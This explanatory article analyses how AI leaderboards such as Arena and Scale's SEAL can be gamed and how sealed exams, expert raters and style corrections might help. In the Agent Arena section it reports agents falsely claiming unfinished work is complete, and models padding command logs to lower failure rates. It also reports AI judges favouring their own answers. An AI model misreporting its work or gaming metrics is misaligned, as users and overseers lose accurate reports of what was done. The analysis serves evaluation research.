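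Randomness in scores might discourage tuning. Suppose a developer is one point behind its rival. If scores were exact, gaining two points through tuning would guarantee first place. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the same gain raises the developer's chance of finishing first by only about 6 percentage points, so tuning may not be worthwhile.

Rotating hidden prompts works only if each developer gets one attempt. A developer with ten private variants benefits from random variation in scores, because it can publish the luckiest one. Without a limit on private tests or a rule that only fresh votes count, rotation could therefore discourage tuning to the test but reward testing many variants.

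Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) considered an employer who rewards several kinds of work without revealing how much each one counts. Applied to a leaderboard, the operator might announce that coding will count for 80% of the score and writing for 20%, or the other way round, and choose at random after entries close. Suppose a developer can raise its coding score by 20 points, its writing score by 20, or both by 10:

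| Developer's choice | Gain if coding counts for 80% | Gain if writing counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All effort on coding | 16 | 4 |
| All effort on writing | 4 | 16 |
| Effort split equally | 10 | 10 |

*Illustration only: gains in points on the combined score.*

Every choice gains 10 points on average, but the equal split carries no risk. A cautious developer will therefore improve both skills, whereas if it knew the weights, it would work only on the one that counted for more. Ederer and colleagues showed that hiding the weights can work better than any scheme that discloses them if the people being evaluated dislike risk and know more about their own strengths than the evaluator does.

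The second condition probably holds for AI developers, but the first is doubtful. A company that cares only about first place might prefer a gamble on 16 points to a guaranteed 10. A large company could also enter two models, one for each set of weights.

In other models, secrecy can do harm. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a classifier can make it less accurate, particularly when its owner doesn't know what people believe about it. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that when people pool what they have learned about a fixed hidden rule, groups with different information differ in how well they can improve. A company that has tested 27 variants has much more information to pool than a laboratory that has tested one.

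Bernheim and Whinston (1998) studied contracts that leave some terms open, which is different from fixing the terms and hiding them. Arena's live prompts are open in this sense. Visitors haven't thought of future prompts yet, so nobody can leak them in advance as an employee could leak a sealed set.

Truong and colleagues conclude that secrecy and randomness help curb gaming in most of these models, though openness can be better if people respond by improving. On a preference leaderboard, it is often hard to tell whether a developer is gaming the test or improving its AI model. A developer that learns voters like clear explanations and trains its AI model to give them may be doing both.

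### Secret prompts with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content secret (the prompts, the answer key, the marking rule and the formula that combines the marks) and publishing its design (the ability the test should measure and evidence that it does so). For example, an operator could keep every prompt secret but announce that its leaderboard measures help with office writing, and publish a study of whether highly ranked models save office workers time.

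The proposal is unclear about whether the scoring formula should be secret. Its definition includes the formula in the secret content, and its discussion of Arena treats the public formula as a weakness, but elsewhere the paper lists scoring criteria among the things to publish. For preference leaderboards, publishing the formula seems better, because outsiders need it to recalculate the ranking and a developer has to win more battles under any reasonable formula. Style control is a partial exception, since a developer that knows Arena corrects for length and headings can add emoticons instead.

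Users need to know the mix of topics to judge whether a ranking applies to their own work, but publishing it also shows developers which topics to tune their models for.

### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an occasional exam for AI models, based on the international olympiads for school pupils. It would run as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including the format of the answers, the limits on time and length, and the method of scoring. They don't reveal the tasks, or even the types of task.
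2. They invite people to propose tasks. Anyone who does so normally can't enter a model in the same round.
3. A small committee chooses a varied set, searches for overlap with existing material, and checks for ambiguities and loopholes.
4. The committee freezes and encrypts the tasks and publishes a hash of the file, so that anyone can later confirm that nobody changed it.
5. Each developer freezes its entry before seeing any task. It hands over an open-weight model as a package, or provides a connection to a closed model and commits to a fixed version.
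6. The organisers run every entry through one harness with the same limits and settings. If they find a bug, they disclose it, fix it and run all the entries again.
7. They publish the results, and then release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

Under the paper's schedule, a first round would produce results in roughly three to four months, and the tasks would become public two to four weeks later. A developer could still compare many variants in-house, but it couldn't use the exam to choose among them. Logging the tasks would also matter less than with a reused set, because the organisers intend to publish them anyway.

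Closed models remain a weak point because the organisers can't be sure that a developer keeps its promise not to change the version. Cruz and Aji would repeat a few tasks to look for inconsistent answers and report closed and open-weight models separately. They suggest only 5 to 10 types of task for the first round, so the ranking could depend heavily on which types the committee chose. They report no trial of the exam in their position paper.

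### How would a sealed exam work with votes?

The exam relies mainly on automatic marking. Cruz and Aji would keep any human judging small-scale and blind, and wouldn't base the ranking mainly on it, because other researchers often fail to reproduce the results of human judging. A preference leaderboard would have to rely mainly on human judging instead.

An operator could collect prompts from volunteers for a month without sending them to any model. After developers froze their entries, the operator would run each model on every prompt and store the answers. Voters would then compare pairs of stored answers without seeing the models' names. The operator would also have to fix in advance how it recruits voters and assigns them to pairs, so that it couldn't choose voters who favour one company.

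Collecting enough votes would be expensive. A margin of ±10 points takes about 4,600 votes per model, according to the formula for the standard error of an Arena score. Since each vote covers two models, a round with 20 models would need about 46,000 votes, and four rounds a year would need about 185,000.

Stored answers also change what people are judging. On Arena, a visitor who asks for help with a letter knows whom it is for and can ask both models to revise it. Someone voting on stored answers to a stranger's prompt lacks that knowledge and can't ask for revisions. The operator could instead freeze the models and hold an ordinary live vote for two weeks. This would preserve real conversations, but the models would no longer all answer the same prompts. Under either design, developers could still train their models to please voters.

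### When scores move but the models don't

Suppose model A wins 65% of its battles with model B on writing prompts but only 45% on coding prompts. The operator replaces a set that was mostly writing with one that is mostly coding:

| Mix of prompts | A's win rate against B | A's lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% writing, 40% coding | 57% | 49 |
| 30% writing, 70% coding | 51% | 7 |
| 10% writing, 90% coding | 47% | −21 |

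A has lost its lead although neither model has changed. Harder prompts can also shrink a lead, even when the topics stay the same. Say A normally beats model C 64% of the time, a lead of 100 points. If half of the new prompts are too hard for either model, and voters split evenly on those, A's win rate falls to 57% and its lead to 49 points.

Scores can also move because Arena's voters change constantly. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses votes on fixed versions of models to study how people's standards have risen. Higher standards alone don't necessarily change a ranking, since voters might just press "both are bad" more often. But if voters become less patient with long answers, wordy models will fall in the ranking.

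Website changes can alter the data too. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July of that year and compared those from its old interface with those from a new one it launched in May.

### Linking one set to the next

One way to compare scores across prompt sets is to include the same anchor models in every round. These should be open-weight models that the operator runs itself, so that nobody else can alter them.

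Suppose three anchors scored 1200, 1250 and 1300 on the spring set. On the summer set, which the operator scores separately, they get 1162, 1209 and 1259. These are drops of 38, 41 and 41 points, so the operator adds the average, 40 points, to every summer score. If the drops were 5, 40 and 75, the average would be the same, but the summer set would clearly favour different abilities, and no single correction could make the two sets comparable.

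The link adds its own uncertainty, with a standard error of about 5 points in the correction when each anchor gets 3,000 votes per round. Anchors also become outdated as models improve, because a battle between an anchor and a new model 400 points ahead provides only about a third as much information as one between equals. If the operator used different anchors for every link, the error would grow to about 18 points after 12 links, enough to obscure most differences between models near the top of Arena.

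Organizers could also repeat some anchor prompts in each round to distinguish a change in the prompts from a change in the voters. Suppose model A's win rate against model B falls from 57% to 51% between rounds. If it stays at 57% on the repeated prompts, the new prompts probably caused the drop. If it falls there too, the voters have probably changed.

Anchor prompts leak more easily than the rest of the set, because a developer that compares its logs from two rounds can see which prompts came back and train on them. Its next model would do well on the anchors and worse on the new prompts, and an operator could wrongly conclude that the new prompts were harder. The operator can reduce this risk by giving the anchor prompts only to models on its own computers. It could also look for this kind of training by checking whether one developer's models do unusually well on old prompts compared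 with other developers' models.

Anchor models have a milder weakness, which is that a developer can download them, study how they answer, and train its own model specifically to beat them. Using several anchors and limiting their share of the battles reduces how much the developer gains from this.

### What rotation costs

Live prompts cost Arena almost nothing because visitors supply them. With a sealed set, the operator has to pay people to write and check the prompts, and pay again each time it replaces them. Each replacement also means gathering new votes for every model the operator wants to keep in the ranking.

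Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. Cruz and Aji cite GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. After other researchers removed faulty questions, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. If the questions had been secret, only the operator could have discovered this.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* instead asks Arena to release all its data. It argues that if data were limited, companies would still have what they have already collected, and wealthy developers could get human preference data elsewhere. Full release would help small laboratories catch up and let outsiders check the rankings. But it would also make overfitting easier for everyone, so the rankings could become fairer to developers but less useful for predicting how models perform for other users. Arena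 would also have to remove any personal information that visitors typed into their conversations.

For sealed sets, an operator can avoid much of this conflict by publishing each set after retiring it. Publication lets everyone check the scores, and it reveals little to developers that have already tested closed models, since they may have the prompts in their logs. The operator would have to withhold any anchor prompts it planned to reuse, so outsiders could check those only after their last round.

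## Would expert raters make rankings harder to game?

Rotating the prompts doesn't change what voters like, so a developer can still train a model to please them. In a podcast interview that Willison quoted in May 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick that could rank near the top. Expert raters, whom an operator chooses for their subject knowledge, should be harder to win over because they can check whether an answer is right.

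### How much do ordinary voters miss?

In July 2026, Arena published a check of more than 2 million factual claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. Its software split each answer into separate claims and dropped those that nobody could verify on the web. AI search agents then estimated the chance that each remaining claim was true. On the text leaderboard, 87% of the claims were true and the average answer made five such claims, so there were about two false claims in every three answers.

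If voters reliably noticed these errors, more accurate models would win more battles. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their accuracy, and called the two "largely orthogonal". Most top models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight in a combined score, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell heavily.

This is good evidence that votes are a poor guide to accuracy, but it doesn't prove that voters overlook mistakes. A voter might spot a wrong date and still prefer that answer to a refusal. A better test would be how often voters chose the less accurate answer when both models had tried to help, but Arena doesn't report that.

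Voters' taste for length is better documented. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that an answer's length affected votes more than headings, bold type or lists did. When they corrected for all four, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The effect of a friendly tone is less clear. The experimental Maverick was chatty, but its answers were also long, so its high rank doesn't show which quality voters were rewarding.

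Collecting more votes can't correct a preference that voters share. If 55% of visitors prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, increasing the number of votes from ten to ten thousand turns an uncertain result into an almost certain win for the wrong answer.

### Expert prompts, ordinary voters

Despite its name, Arena Expert, which Arena launched on 5 November 2025, still uses ordinary voters. It ranks models separately on prompts that require unusually deep reasoning and make specific demands, about 5.5% of the total. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) described an earlier, much broader category, with seven criteria for a hard prompt, including domain knowledge and technical accuracy. About a third of Arena's prompts now count as hard.

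Arena introduced eight occupational categories on the same day, including law and government, medicine and healthcare, and software. These categories also describe the prompt, so a question about a lease goes into the legal category whether a lawyer or a tenant asked it. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, has instead sorted its users by the latest job title on their résumés.

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes the expert prompts as coming from "expert users", but LMArena selects them by the question asked. Someone who asks for help with an obscure step in a proof probably knows more mathematics than the average visitor, and also votes on the answers. However, a student who pastes in an exam question would pass this filter too.

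The choice of prompts greatly changes the rankings. In LMArena's data from 1 December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts and Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440. By the Arena formula, Opus would beat Grok in about 49% of battles on general prompts and 65% on expert ones. Across 139 models, those that reason at length before answering scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the others scored a median of 9 points lower. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower.

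The comparison changes both the questions and the voters, so any difference in rankings could come from expert users being less swayed by charm or from harder questions favoring models that reason well. To separate the two effects, Arena would need experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same pairs of answers.

### The price of a small sample

Arena ranks the models in a category by its usual method, using only the conversations in that category. If 5.5% of a model's votes count, its margin of error grows by a factor of

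$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.055}} \approx 4.3$$

A model with 20,000 votes overall would have about 1,100 expert votes, and its margin of error would grow from about ±5 points to just over ±20. Arena would need 18 times as many votes to restore the original precision.

This matters when the gap between models is small. The 105 points between Opus and Grok would stand out easily, but a 20-point gap would not, because two equally good models with 1,100 votes each would differ by that much about 18% of the time. So Arena Expert can distinguish models that score far apart on specialists' questions, but fewer of those that score close together.

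Smaller samples also let a developer gain more by picking the luckiest of several private variants. A variant with 1,000 votes has about 55 expert votes, so its expert score has a standard error of about 47 points. A developer that tested ten identical variants and released the one with the best expert score would gain about 72 points by luck, compared with 17 on the main leaderboard.

Developers can also choose which ranking to advertise. Suppose five models are equally good in all eight occupations, and chance decides the leader of each ranking separately. Each model then has an 83% chance of coming first in at least one. A company could announce that its model leads in medicine without mentioning the other seven rankings.

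A developer can tune a model to the filter by finding out roughly what it selects and training on long technical questions. That might well produce a better model, but it could also produce one that answers with more jargon and apparent rigour, which a voter who can't check the working may take for expertise.

### Checking the raters

An operator that wants real experts has to test candidates. It could check a doctor's licence, interview her about her field, and then show her pairs of answers, one of which contains a planted error. If she keeps choosing the correct answer, the operator would let her judge live battles on medical prompts.

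Suppose the entry test has 20 pairs and the pass mark is 16. A rater who guesses will pass about 0.6% of the time, one who is right 70% of the time will pass about 24% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time will pass about 96% of the time. The test is therefore better at keeping out guessers than at separating fair raters from excellent ones. The operator could learn more by adding more pairs with known answers to the live work, provided the raters can't recognise them or share the answers.

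Testing raters with planted errors would make it harder to win with a fluent wrong answer, but the tests work only where an answer key exists. An operator can plant a wrong dose in a medical answer, for example, but has no objective way to make the opening of a short story worse.

Many expert evaluations avoid this problem by not using preference votes. Mercor, which supplies expert labour to AI companies, has specialists grade models on professional tasks in its APEX benchmarks. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) contains 1,346 tasks in 80 categories, including finance, law and healthcare, and marks answers against rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain. Answers earn no marks for a charming introduction. But an answer that lists every consideration that might be relevant will probably score higher than one that covers only the few that matter, so a developer could still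 gain by making answers longer.

### Counting some votes more than others

An operator can give experts more influence without excluding ordinary voters. It can test each voter on pairs of responses where the better one is already known, then give more weight to the votes of those who do well.

Suppose voters compare a terse, accurate model with a charming, error-prone one. Experts prefer the accurate model 80% of the time, ordinary voters prefer it 45% of the time, and experts cast 5% of the votes. If all votes count equally, the accurate model wins about 47% of the vote and finishes 23 Elo points behind. If each expert's vote counts ten times, it wins 57% of the weighted vote and finishes about 49 points ahead.

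Weighting costs less precision than throwing the other votes away. With $w_i$ as the weight of vote $i$, the number of equal votes that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

In this example, the 10,000 votes have an effective sample size of about 3,500. The margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be if all votes counted equally, compared with about 4.5 times as wide for a ranking that used only the 500 expert votes.

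The weight of ten is arbitrary, though, and it decides which model wins. An operator would have to set the weights before seeing the ranking and publish them, or developers would reasonably suspect it of choosing a winner.

Measuring voters' accuracy by how often they agree with everyone else would also be a mistake. It would give the most weight to voters who share the majority's preference for headings, and reduce the weight of a chemist who noticed an error that others missed.

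Arena has tried simpler ways of treating voters differently. Its filter for abnormal voting patterns in effect gives some people a weight of zero. When Arena launched video leaderboards in August 2025, several people could vote on the same pair of videos, so it published a main ranking from all anonymous votes and another from the votes of the people who wrote the prompts, who knew what the videos were supposed to look like even though they may have known nothing about film. Arena ended the distinction in March 2026, after limiting voting to the person who wrote the prompt.

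### Do experts agree, and what do they cost?

Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to look up the facts and rejudge two sets of early Arena battles, which took three to five minutes a battle. The students agreed with the original voters on 72% to 83% of the battles, and with each other on about 79% in one set and 90% in the other.

In those figures, the crowd agreed with the experts nearly as often as the experts agreed among themselves, which suggests that ordinary votes have some value. But every battle matched GPT-4 Turbo against a much weaker model, so the better answer was often obvious. The graduate students who served as experts also aren't specialists in everything that Arena's visitors ask about. If two of today's leading models answered a difficult legal question, agreement could be much lower, both between the crowd and the experts and among the experts themselves.

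Disagreement among experts also limits what a panel can settle. If two raters are each right 89% of the time and make mistakes independently, they will agree on only about 80% of battles. An operator could ask three experts to judge every battle and take the majority view, but this would triple the price.

If a judgement takes four minutes and an expert costs $60 an hour, each vote costs $4. The 46,000 votes for a 20-model ranking would then cost $184,000, and four rounds a year would cost about $740,000, excluding recruitment and testing. Separate rankings for eight occupations would bring the total to about $6 million a year. Senior doctors and lawyers would charge more, and checking a long answer carefully could take half an hour.

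Arena could probably afford a single expert ranking. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimated Arena's annualised revenue at $100 million in June 2026 in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. A university group could not easily pay for an expert ranking. AI judges would be far cheaper, but Arena reported in September 2026 that they preferred their own answers 70% more often than people preferred those answers.

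### Correcting for style instead

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024 as a way of keeping the ordinary voters and subtracting some of their tastes. It adds terms for length, headings, bold type and lists to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A - gz)/400}}, \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

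Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, and $g$ is the effect of length, which the software estimates from the votes along with the models' scores. If A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, then $z$ is 0.5. If $g$ is 80 points, the formula attributes 40 points of A's advantage to length. A model that led by 50 points on raw votes would lead by 10 after the correction.

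Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be better for reasons unrelated to style, for example because it explains each step, and the correction can remove credit for that too. In August 2025, Arena found that style influenced votes differently in search than in other tasks, and it made the uncorrected scores the default for search while it investigated. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar correction that also covers loading time, since a voter may prefer whichever answer loads first.

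A developer can add emoticons, which the correction doesn't cover, or exploit the formula's use of one value of $g$ for every prompt. Suppose length is worth 120 points on requests for essays and nothing on quick factual questions, and the software sets $g$ to 60. A model that writes long essays ($z = 0.5$) gains 60 points from voters and loses only 30 to the correction. If it keeps its factual answers short ($z = -0.5$), voters don't mind and the correction adds 30. Its score rises by 30 points on both kinds of prompt. However, writing at length only when readers want it is part of writing well.

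Arena's optional ranking for factual accuracy addresses errors more directly. By default, it weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. Because it averages accuracy over the claims in an answer, a developer could train a model to surround a doubtful claim with safe ones. An answer with one false claim in five averages 80%, and adding five obviously true claims raises that to 90%.

### Scoring what happens during the work

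In Agent Arena, which launched in June 2026, a visitor gives one AI agent a job, such as building a website, instead of judging a battle. The agent can search the web, write files and run commands. Arena assigns the model at random and compares its results with those of the average model (Arena, 2026). Without random assignment, one model might look better merely because people gave it easier jobs.

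The launch announcement mentioned file downloads, but the original score's five measures didn't include them. By November 2026, Arena was averaging four measures: whether users confirm that the job is done, whether they praise more than they complain, how well the model responds to corrections, and how reliably it runs commands. The first three depend on users' reactions, so a pleasant manner can still raise a model's score.

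Such measures can reward the wrong behaviour, and Arena replaced two of them in the autumn of 2026. The original measure of corrections counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to succeed. The original measure of commands counted how quickly a model recovered from an error and gave no credit for avoiding errors.

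The new command score measures failures per command, so a developer could lower it by training a model to run harmless extra commands. If a model fails twice in 20 commands, adding 20 harmless ones cuts its failure rate from 10% to 5%. A model could also claim that unfinished work is complete and invite the user to press the approval button. Arena has seen agents make such false claims, and has tracked them in a separate Alignment Index since October 2026. An expert user would catch more of them, but Agent Arena relies on whoever submits the job, expert or not.

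### The case against experts

Expert raters also have stylistic preferences. Lawyers may like cautious answers full of qualifications, and programmers may like terse ones. A developer that learns this can train a model to add qualifications, just as it can train one to use headings. Lawyers might rate that model highly even if its answers annoy a tenant who only wants to know whether the landlord can keep the deposit.

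A ranking built on specialists' questions also leaves out most of what people do with these models. Arena Expert excludes about 94% of Arena's prompts, including most requests for a birthday poem or a polite email. Ordinary users are arguably the right judges of those responses, since the writing needs to please people like them.

The panel's small size is a more serious weakness. If 200 experts supplied the 46,000 votes in the earlier example, each would judge 230 battles, which would take about 15 hours. A developer could hire 20 of them afterwards to rate its own drafts and learn what the panel likes. It might also try to buy votes. If 10 of the 200 experts could recognise its model's style and always voted for it, a 50% win rate would rise to 52.5%, adding about 17 points to the model's rating. The developer would need to control 5% of the votes in its model's battles to get the same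 effect on the open site.

Developers may not need to seek out expert raters, since some may already produce their training data. Sacra lists Mercor, Scale AI, Surge and Prolific in the market for human data that developers use to train models. A specialist who works through one of these companies could write training examples for a model and then judge that model on a leaderboard. The leaderboard's operator would have to ask raters about such work and keep them out of battles that involve a recent client.

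Several companies that argue for expert evaluation would profit from it. Mercor's comparison of Arena with APEX promotes APEX, which is Mercor's own product. Scale AI, which Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) calls a data-labelling start-up, competes directly with Arena. Arena has the opposite interest, because its business depends on votes that visitors cast for free.

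An outsider could test whether expert raters make rankings harder to game by having qualified raters judge 2,000 of the Maverick battles that LMArena released. At $4 a judgement, this would cost about $8,000. If the experts liked Maverick's answers as much as the original voters did, expert panels would offer little protection against other models that developers tune to charm raters.

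## Are private leaderboards such as Scale's SEAL harder to game?

The operator of a private leaderboard keeps the prompts hidden and chooses the raters. The best-known example is SEAL, which the data company Scale AI launched in May 2024 and named after its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. SEAL's original rules blocked several tactics that work on Arena. But Scale has since changed its leaderboards a great deal, and it sells training data to some of the companies it ranks.

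### How SEAL worked at launch

Scale AI promised "curated private datasets that can't be gamed" in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024). Subject experts wrote the prompts from scratch, and Scale put the prompts through several rounds of review. It interviewed its raters and tested them on tasks with known answers. The first four leaderboards covered coding, instruction following, Spanish and mathematics.

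According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each of Scale's tests had roughly 1,000 prompts. In every subject except mathematics, Scale gave a pair of models 50 prompts at a time, and raters decided which answer was better and by how much. They used a list of criteria, 12 for instruction following and 16 for Spanish. For mathematics, Scale marked answers right or wrong.

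Style was one of the criteria for Spanish, so presentation could still affect the result. The small number of judgements also made the scores imprecise. In a 2024 copy of Scale AI's *Leaderboards*, the top coding model scored 1165±33 and GPT-4o, in third place, scored 1125 with a margin of 27 to 28 points. The intervals overlap, so the order could have been due to chance.

### One encounter per developer

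SEAL's most unusual rule is that once Scale has sent a leaderboard's prompts to any of a developer's models, no more of that developer's models can join the leaderboard. If Scale tested a Google model in May, a Google model released in September could not join, because Google could have logged the prompts.

The rule stops a developer from tuning a new model to prompts that an older one has already answered. It also blocks most best-of-N selection, because a developer with a disappointing score can't return with another variant. A developer can still have several models in its first round. The launch covered 11 models from five developers. At least two of the models were from OpenAI, but Scale published their scores.

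The rule doesn't prevent developers from learning what expert raters like in general, or from choosing among variants in-house before Scale tests anything.

It also makes the leaderboard go out of date quickly. To rank Google's September model, Scale would need a new set of prompts, and it would have to run the older models on that set too for a direct comparison. Scale planned to refresh its leaderboards several times a year. Fully refreshing four leaderboards four times a year would take about 16,000 new prompts.

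Between refreshes, the rule favours developers that enter late. A company that first encounters the prompts in December can enter its December model, while rivals that entered in May can't replace their May models.

Scale therefore allowed exceptions for major launches where it believed the risk of overfitting was low. It would show these models in grey, with a warning. This is a sensible compromise for readers who want to know about new models, but a major launch is also when a developer has the most to gain from tuning.

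### What SEAL has become

Scale folded SEAL's work into a larger research group in March 2026, as Liu (2026) announced in *Introducing Scale Labs*. By 22 October, Scale Labs listed 19 leaderboards on subjects such as software engineering, finance, law and drug discovery. People write the tasks and the marking criteria, and AI models do much of the marking. Most SEAL leaderboards are therefore no longer preference leaderboards, so voters' tastes matter less.

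Much of Scale's data is no longer secret. Scale describes it as a mixture of private and open-source sets. One leaderboard, MCP-Atlas, tests how well models use tools such as search engines and databases. It began as a private leaderboard, but Scale Labs has since published 500 of its 1,000 tasks and kept the rest hidden. An AI judge compares each answer with a list of correct claims.

Publishing half the tasks lets outsiders look for overfitting. Scale has released 20 models' scores on the full set and on the public half, so anyone can calculate their scores on the hidden half. GPT-5.5, for example, passed 79.4% of the public tasks and 75.3% of all tasks, so it must have passed about 71.2% of the hidden ones. It ranked fourth on the public half and sixth on the hidden half.

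Nineteen of the 20 models did better on the public tasks, by an average of 5.6 percentage points across all 20. Developers may have trained on those tasks, or the tasks may be easier. The second explanation seems more likely, because o3-pro, one of the oldest models on the list, had a gap of 8.6 points, slightly more than GPT-5.5's. If developers had been training on the public tasks, the newer models should have had larger gaps.

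Scale has moved SWE-Bench Pro, which tests coding agents on real software projects, further towards public data. An earlier 2026 copy of Scale AI's *Leaderboards* had one ranking based on open-source projects and another based on companies' private code. The private ranking was missing in October, and both rankings in the new version use open-source projects. The top model on the full set scores 99.4%, which leaves almost no room to separate the best models.

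Scale Labs still includes the first-encounter rule on its list of leaderboards, but it is hard to see how the rule applies to MCP-Atlas. On 25 October that leaderboard included ten Anthropic models from several generations. Scale also rescored every model in April 2026 after changing the test's settings, which probably meant sending the hidden tasks to the developers again. Scale may have replaced the tasks or treated later models as exceptions, but the leaderboard's description doesn't mention either.

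The outside review that Scale promised in 2024 is also missing from its October 2026 list of leaderboards. Truong and colleagues, whose case studies of private benchmarks included SEAL, described the review as planned rather than completed.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale returned to preference voting in September 2025 with SEAL Showdown. The voters are contributors to Outlier, the platform where Scale recruits people to produce and check training data. Scale gives them free access to leading AI models through a chat app and occasionally asks them to compare two answers. Voting is unpaid, and contributors can skip any comparison or opt out altogether, according to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025).

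A Showdown battle takes place during an ordinary conversation:

1. A contributor chats with a model of their choice.
2. The app offers a comparison, which the contributor can decline before seeing either answer.
3. The contributor sees one answer from the current model and one from an opponent, without names.
4. The contributor chooses the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad".
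5. The app reveals the names and continues the conversation from the winning answer, or from the current model's answer after a tie.

This gives Scale votes on real tasks from people who know what they want. But a contributor may recognise the style of the model they have been using, so Scale corrects for any advantage this gives.

Scale verifies contributors and allows each person one account, which makes it harder to rig the vote with fake accounts. Individual voters also have little influence. In Scale AI's technical report, people with fewer than 20 battles each cast 95.3% of the votes.

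The voters aren't a cross-section of the public, since 88.6% had been to college and their median age was 31. Scale's claim that 56.6% held "an advanced or professional degree" overstates their qualifications, because its "professional" group includes people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job. Only 21.3% had completed or enrolled in a doctoral-level programme.

These voters, too, favoured longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also favoured answers that loaded more slowly, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. Scale's style correction moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

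### Does a 60-day embargo prevent tuning?

Scale promises never to give outsiders the votes it uses for Showdown's rankings. It also won't sell, license or share similar data that is less than 60 days old.

The embargo denies developers the newest conversations, but voters' tastes change slowly, so two-month-old data is still useful for tuning. A longer embargo would hinder tuning to current topics more than tuning to voters' tastes.

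The embargo also doesn't cover the prompts that reach the developers of closed models directly, as they do on Arena. These developers still learn what people ask, though not necessarily how they vote.

A developer might also hire the same contributors through Scale to write or rate training examples. The embargo might not apply if those examples differed enough from Showdown's conversations, but the developer would still learn the tastes of people who vote on its models.

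Showdown's other rules address selective reporting. Scale ranks only publicly available models, keeps each score up for at least 30 days, and promises 30 days' notice before removing a model, so a developer can't quietly withdraw a public model after a bad result. The technical report does not mention whether developers may test private variants on Showdown and use the results to choose which model to release. Scale acknowledges that Showdown "could be subject to manipulation".

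It is unclear whether Showdown is still running, and Scale may have let it lapse without announcing it. In May 2026, a copy of the Scale Labs front page showed 45,500 votes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55,200 for the chat version of GPT-5.2. In early September, the site still showed the same five leading models with almost the same scores, and the newest dated from April. By 5 November, Scale Labs had dropped Showdown from its site menu, and none of the 28 posts listed on its blog announced a closure.

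### Scale's customers and its largest investor

Scale has a commercial interest in which models rank well. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while also ranking AI models. They worry that a company in this position might design tests that favor its clients and disadvantage smaller developers who aren't customers.

The conflict grew in 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale. Meta received a 49% non-voting stake at a valuation of $29 billion, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). The lack of voting rights limits Meta's formal control. But Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, is chairman of Scale, which runs the leaderboards, and chief AI officer of Meta, which competes on them. Meta is also a Scale customer.

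Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Scale had lost notable customers and announced job cuts in the months after Meta's investment. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that works with AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Google. If Meta's rivals buy less from Scale, Scale has less reason to favour them, which makes its tie to Meta more of a concern.

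Meta's Muse models led at least five of Scale's 19 leaderboards in October 2026. They took the top three places on three of these, which cover finance, law and support for people in distress. This pattern could reflect a bias towards Meta, but it could also reflect hard work by Meta on professional advice and crisis support. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led most of the other leaderboards.

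Showdown's early results are evidence against crude favouritism towards Meta. Three months after Meta's investment, Scale placed Meta's Llama 4 Maverick joint last among 13 models and an OpenAI model first. In its November 2025 *SEAL Showdown* update, Scale reported that voters disliked the reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came 19th of 22. Scale repeated the comparison with people who wrote prompts specifically to test the models, and GPT-5 lost most of its battles against 11 of 12 opponents, including Maverick. That result was bad for a rival of Meta's, but OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat shared first place in the ranking of 22. Outsiders can't recheck these results because Scale keeps the votes private.

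### Can raters be biased without trying?

Even if everyone at Scale is honest, raters who have also written training answers for a developer may prefer that developer's model because the model has learned to write like them.

To estimate the size of this effect, Bansal and Maini used two AI models in place of human raters. GPT-4o played the staff of one data company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the staff of another. The researchers chose these two because they had almost the same Arena score at the time. The experiment had four steps:

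1. GPT-4o and Claude each answered the same 10,000 instructions.
2. The researchers trained model A on GPT-4o's answers and model B on Claude's.
3. Models A and B both answered 805 new queries.
4. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which model's answer was better.

| Judge | Preferred A | Preferred B | Elo of A | Elo of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
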